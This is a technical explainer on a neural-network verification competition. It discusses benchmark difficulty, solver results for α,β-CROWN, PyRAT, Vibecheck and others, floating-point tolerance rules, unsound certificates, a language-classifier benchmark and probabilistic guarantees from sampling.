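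On a benchmark that classifies malware, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so that benchmark can hardly distinguish between current solvers.

Running times also depend on how well hidden the adversarial examples are. Among the first hundred TinyImageNet instances, α,β-CROWN found each of its examples in 1.1 to 1.5 seconds, while many certificates took 20 to 60 seconds. On SoundnessBench, certificates took less than a second, but the planted examples took between 20 and 113 seconds to find.

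### Parameters and difficulty

If the number of parameters determined difficulty, the programs would do worst on the largest networks. The table shows that they don't.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may change | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
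| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

VGGNet16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN certified every VGGNet16 instance. In some of these, only one pixel can change. In the first convolutional layer, that pixel affects only the neurons whose filters cover it, so the solver has far fewer unstable neurons to handle than the network's size suggests.

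The vision transformers are small, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and they label about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The allowed perturbation is also small, at 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. But as Brix and colleagues note, these networks contain bilinear and softmax operations. A bilinear operation multiplies two values that both depend on the input, and softmax uses exponentials, so fixing the state of every ReLU still leaves a nonlinear problem.

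Products are also harder to split than ReLUs, which become exact after one split. Suppose two values each range from −1 to 1. When both are zero, their product is zero, but the tightest linear limits on the product allow anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the first range at zero reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5, and reducing it further takes more splits.

The comparison does not control for time limits or instance selection. VGGNet16 instances have an average time limit of 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The α,β-CROWN team removed any transformer instance if a CROWN-like method could certify it or if PGD found an adversarial example with 1,000 restarts. The results therefore show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty, but they do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the transformer design.

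Two other benchmarks in the table support the same point. LSNC-ReLU checks whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. It has only 275 parameters, but the property covers a region of states instead of small changes to one input. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck certified any of its instances. The traffic-sign networks replace ReLUs with a function that jumps between −1 and 1, so gradient attacks get little useful information. No program certified any of those instances, and adversarial examples were also hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

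### What happened when networks became wider

Kaulen's study to create a benchmark for the 2026 competition provides a more controlled test of size. He trained three pairs of image classifiers to be certifiably robust. The two networks in each pair had the same data and budget, but one was wider. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, 60,000 tasks in total, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task.

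The last column of the table adds the timeouts to the certified images. It gives the highest possible share of images with no adversarial example within the budget.

| Images and budget | Network | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
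| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At a budget of 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network caused more than twice as many timeouts as the narrower one. Its certified share is lower, but the upper limit on its robust share is higher, so either network could be the more robust one. At 8/255, the two networks caused almost the same number of timeouts.

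Training is a likely explanation. Training against larger perturbations favours stable neurons more strongly, which can offset the additional width. The 8/255 networks are less accurate on unaltered images (about 57%, compared with 84–85%), which is consistent with stronger restrictions during training. But the study can't confirm this explanation because it includes only one network of each kind and doesn't report the number of unstable neurons.

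The solver timed out on 2,994 tasks, or 5%. At 1,000 seconds each, these tasks took almost 35 days of computing time.

Kaulen selected ten instances per network for the competition, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found all 11 adversarial examples that α,β-CROWN found, but produced none of the 27 certificates that α,β-CROWN did.

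### When a numerical result counts as an example

An example is harder to check when its margin is very close to zero. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs can therefore compute slightly different scores for the same network and input.

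Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints to account for this. However, a tolerance on the input enlarges the region being searched. In the two-input network with ε = 1.24999, the smallest margin is 0.00002, so no adversarial example exists. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, a program could submit x1 = 1.25009, where the margin is −0.00018. One program could then correctly certify that no adversarial example exists, while another had an example accepted for the same problem.

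Since 2026, Ladner and colleagues have required the input to meet its constraints exactly. They run the network in a fixed software environment and use its output to classify the example:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the example is correct and overrules any certificate from another program.
- If the output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the example still earns full points but can't overrule a certificate.

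In the two-input network, the new rule rejects x1 = 1.25009 because that value lies outside the box. It still gives full points for (1.24999, 0), even though the margin there is slightly positive. A program that correctly certifies the box also keeps its points. The organisers describe the rule as a compromise, because the reference software also rounds its results.

Rounding also affects certificates. Most verifiers prove a property of the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program uses rounded numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques for verifying neural networks therefore cannot rule out faults in the software itself. It presents 912 test problems written in C, including complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and evaluates eight general software verifiers on them. The developers of PyRAT, a competition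 entry, state that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Certificates that nobody checks

A program loses points for a false certificate only if another program finds a valid example, so the results include certificates that are not proofs. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near those with the most extreme outputs, and reports a certificate if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". It still earned full marks on two benchmarks and received points for 204 certificates overall.

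On the vision transformer benchmark, a program called ACT reported certificates for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN certified 123. Because scores are relative to the best program, this reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 61.5. A long PGD search had already found no adversarial examples for these instances, and the α,β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, where eight instances had valid adversarial examples, ACT found one and received penalties on the other seven. ACT's transformer certificates may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence that they are.

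Brix and colleagues report an earlier case on the same benchmark, in which the 2024 version of Marabou gave unsound results on vision transformers. Marabou used the commercial solver Gurobi for part of the work, and Gurobi could report that no solution existed for problems where adversarial examples were expected.

SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench reduce this risk by including problems with known answers. But a program can pass both and still contain errors in operations they don't test, such as softmax. Vibecheck's lack of penalties is therefore encouraging but does not prove that all its certificates are valid. A more direct solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every solver to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

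### Limits on comparing solvers and years

The competition is also a limited measure of progress because participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the regular track. In 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and those seven contain 30% of the instances. The benchmarks are therefore not a random sample of the networks people use, though this doesn't mean the results are unfair.

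Teams can also tune their programs. In 2025, they chose their settings before the final test instances were public, but they already knew the benchmarks. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different approach for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say their program runs without tuning, which they describe as unusual. Someone who applies a competition program to a new network may therefore get weaker results. Kaulen offers SuperSimple partly to indicate what people without expert knowledge can achieve.

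The benchmarks change each year, so a higher share of solved instances doesn't necessarily mean better solvers. The organisers propose adding benchmarks designed to track progress over time. The aircraft networks are the closest existing equivalent. Some of the original checks took days or never finished, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement. The networks also have only five inputs, so the improvement is weak evidence of similar progress on image classifiers.

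### Language models

In the competition's main language benchmark, safeNLP, solvers verify only a small classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier takes 30 of these numbers as input. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two output scores. One version recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical queries.

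To define the allowed changes, the benchmark's developers produce variants of a sentence by changing characters or words, or by having another language model rephrase it. They convert the variants into numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them. The solver must show that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box.

α,β-CROWN solved every instance, with 418 certificates and 662 examples. But a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, so an example doesn't necessarily reveal wording that fools the system. A certificate has the opposite gap, since a new paraphrase could produce numbers outside the box. The language model that converts sentences into numbers is not part of the verified network.

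Verifiers can handle some larger transformers when very few inputs change. The cGAN benchmark includes image generators based on vision transformers, and its networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards verifying large GPT models. However, none of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe contains a model that generates text, so the competition provides no evidence that complete methods can certify such a model.

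### Probabilistic guarantees

A weaker, probabilistic guarantee can apply to much larger networks. It covers an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution, rather than every allowed input. NNV and its successor n2v both include methods that derive such guarantees from samples using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. NNV's developers say this approach scales better to large networks and inputs than their other methods.

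The basic method needs no knowledge of the network's structure. It draws 999 inputs independently from the box and records the smallest margin. If one more input is drawn from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to have the smallest margin, apart from ties. The probability that the new input's margin is below the recorded minimum is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. If that minimum is positive, the method supports a 99.9% guarantee for the new input, averaged over repeated draws of all the samples. It takes 999 forward passes, however many unstable neurons the network has.

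The guarantee applies to random inputs, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. At ε = 1.26, adversarial examples fill about 0.4% of the box around (0, 0) in the two-input network. A sample of 99 random inputs would miss all of them about two times in three, and would then support a 99% guarantee for the next random input. That guarantee would be correct, since the network classifies 99.6% of the box correctly. Yet (1.26, 0) is an adversarial example, and a gradient search can find one from most starting points. A larger sample with no errors would support a stronger guarantee, but no finite sample can prove that the probability of an error is zero.
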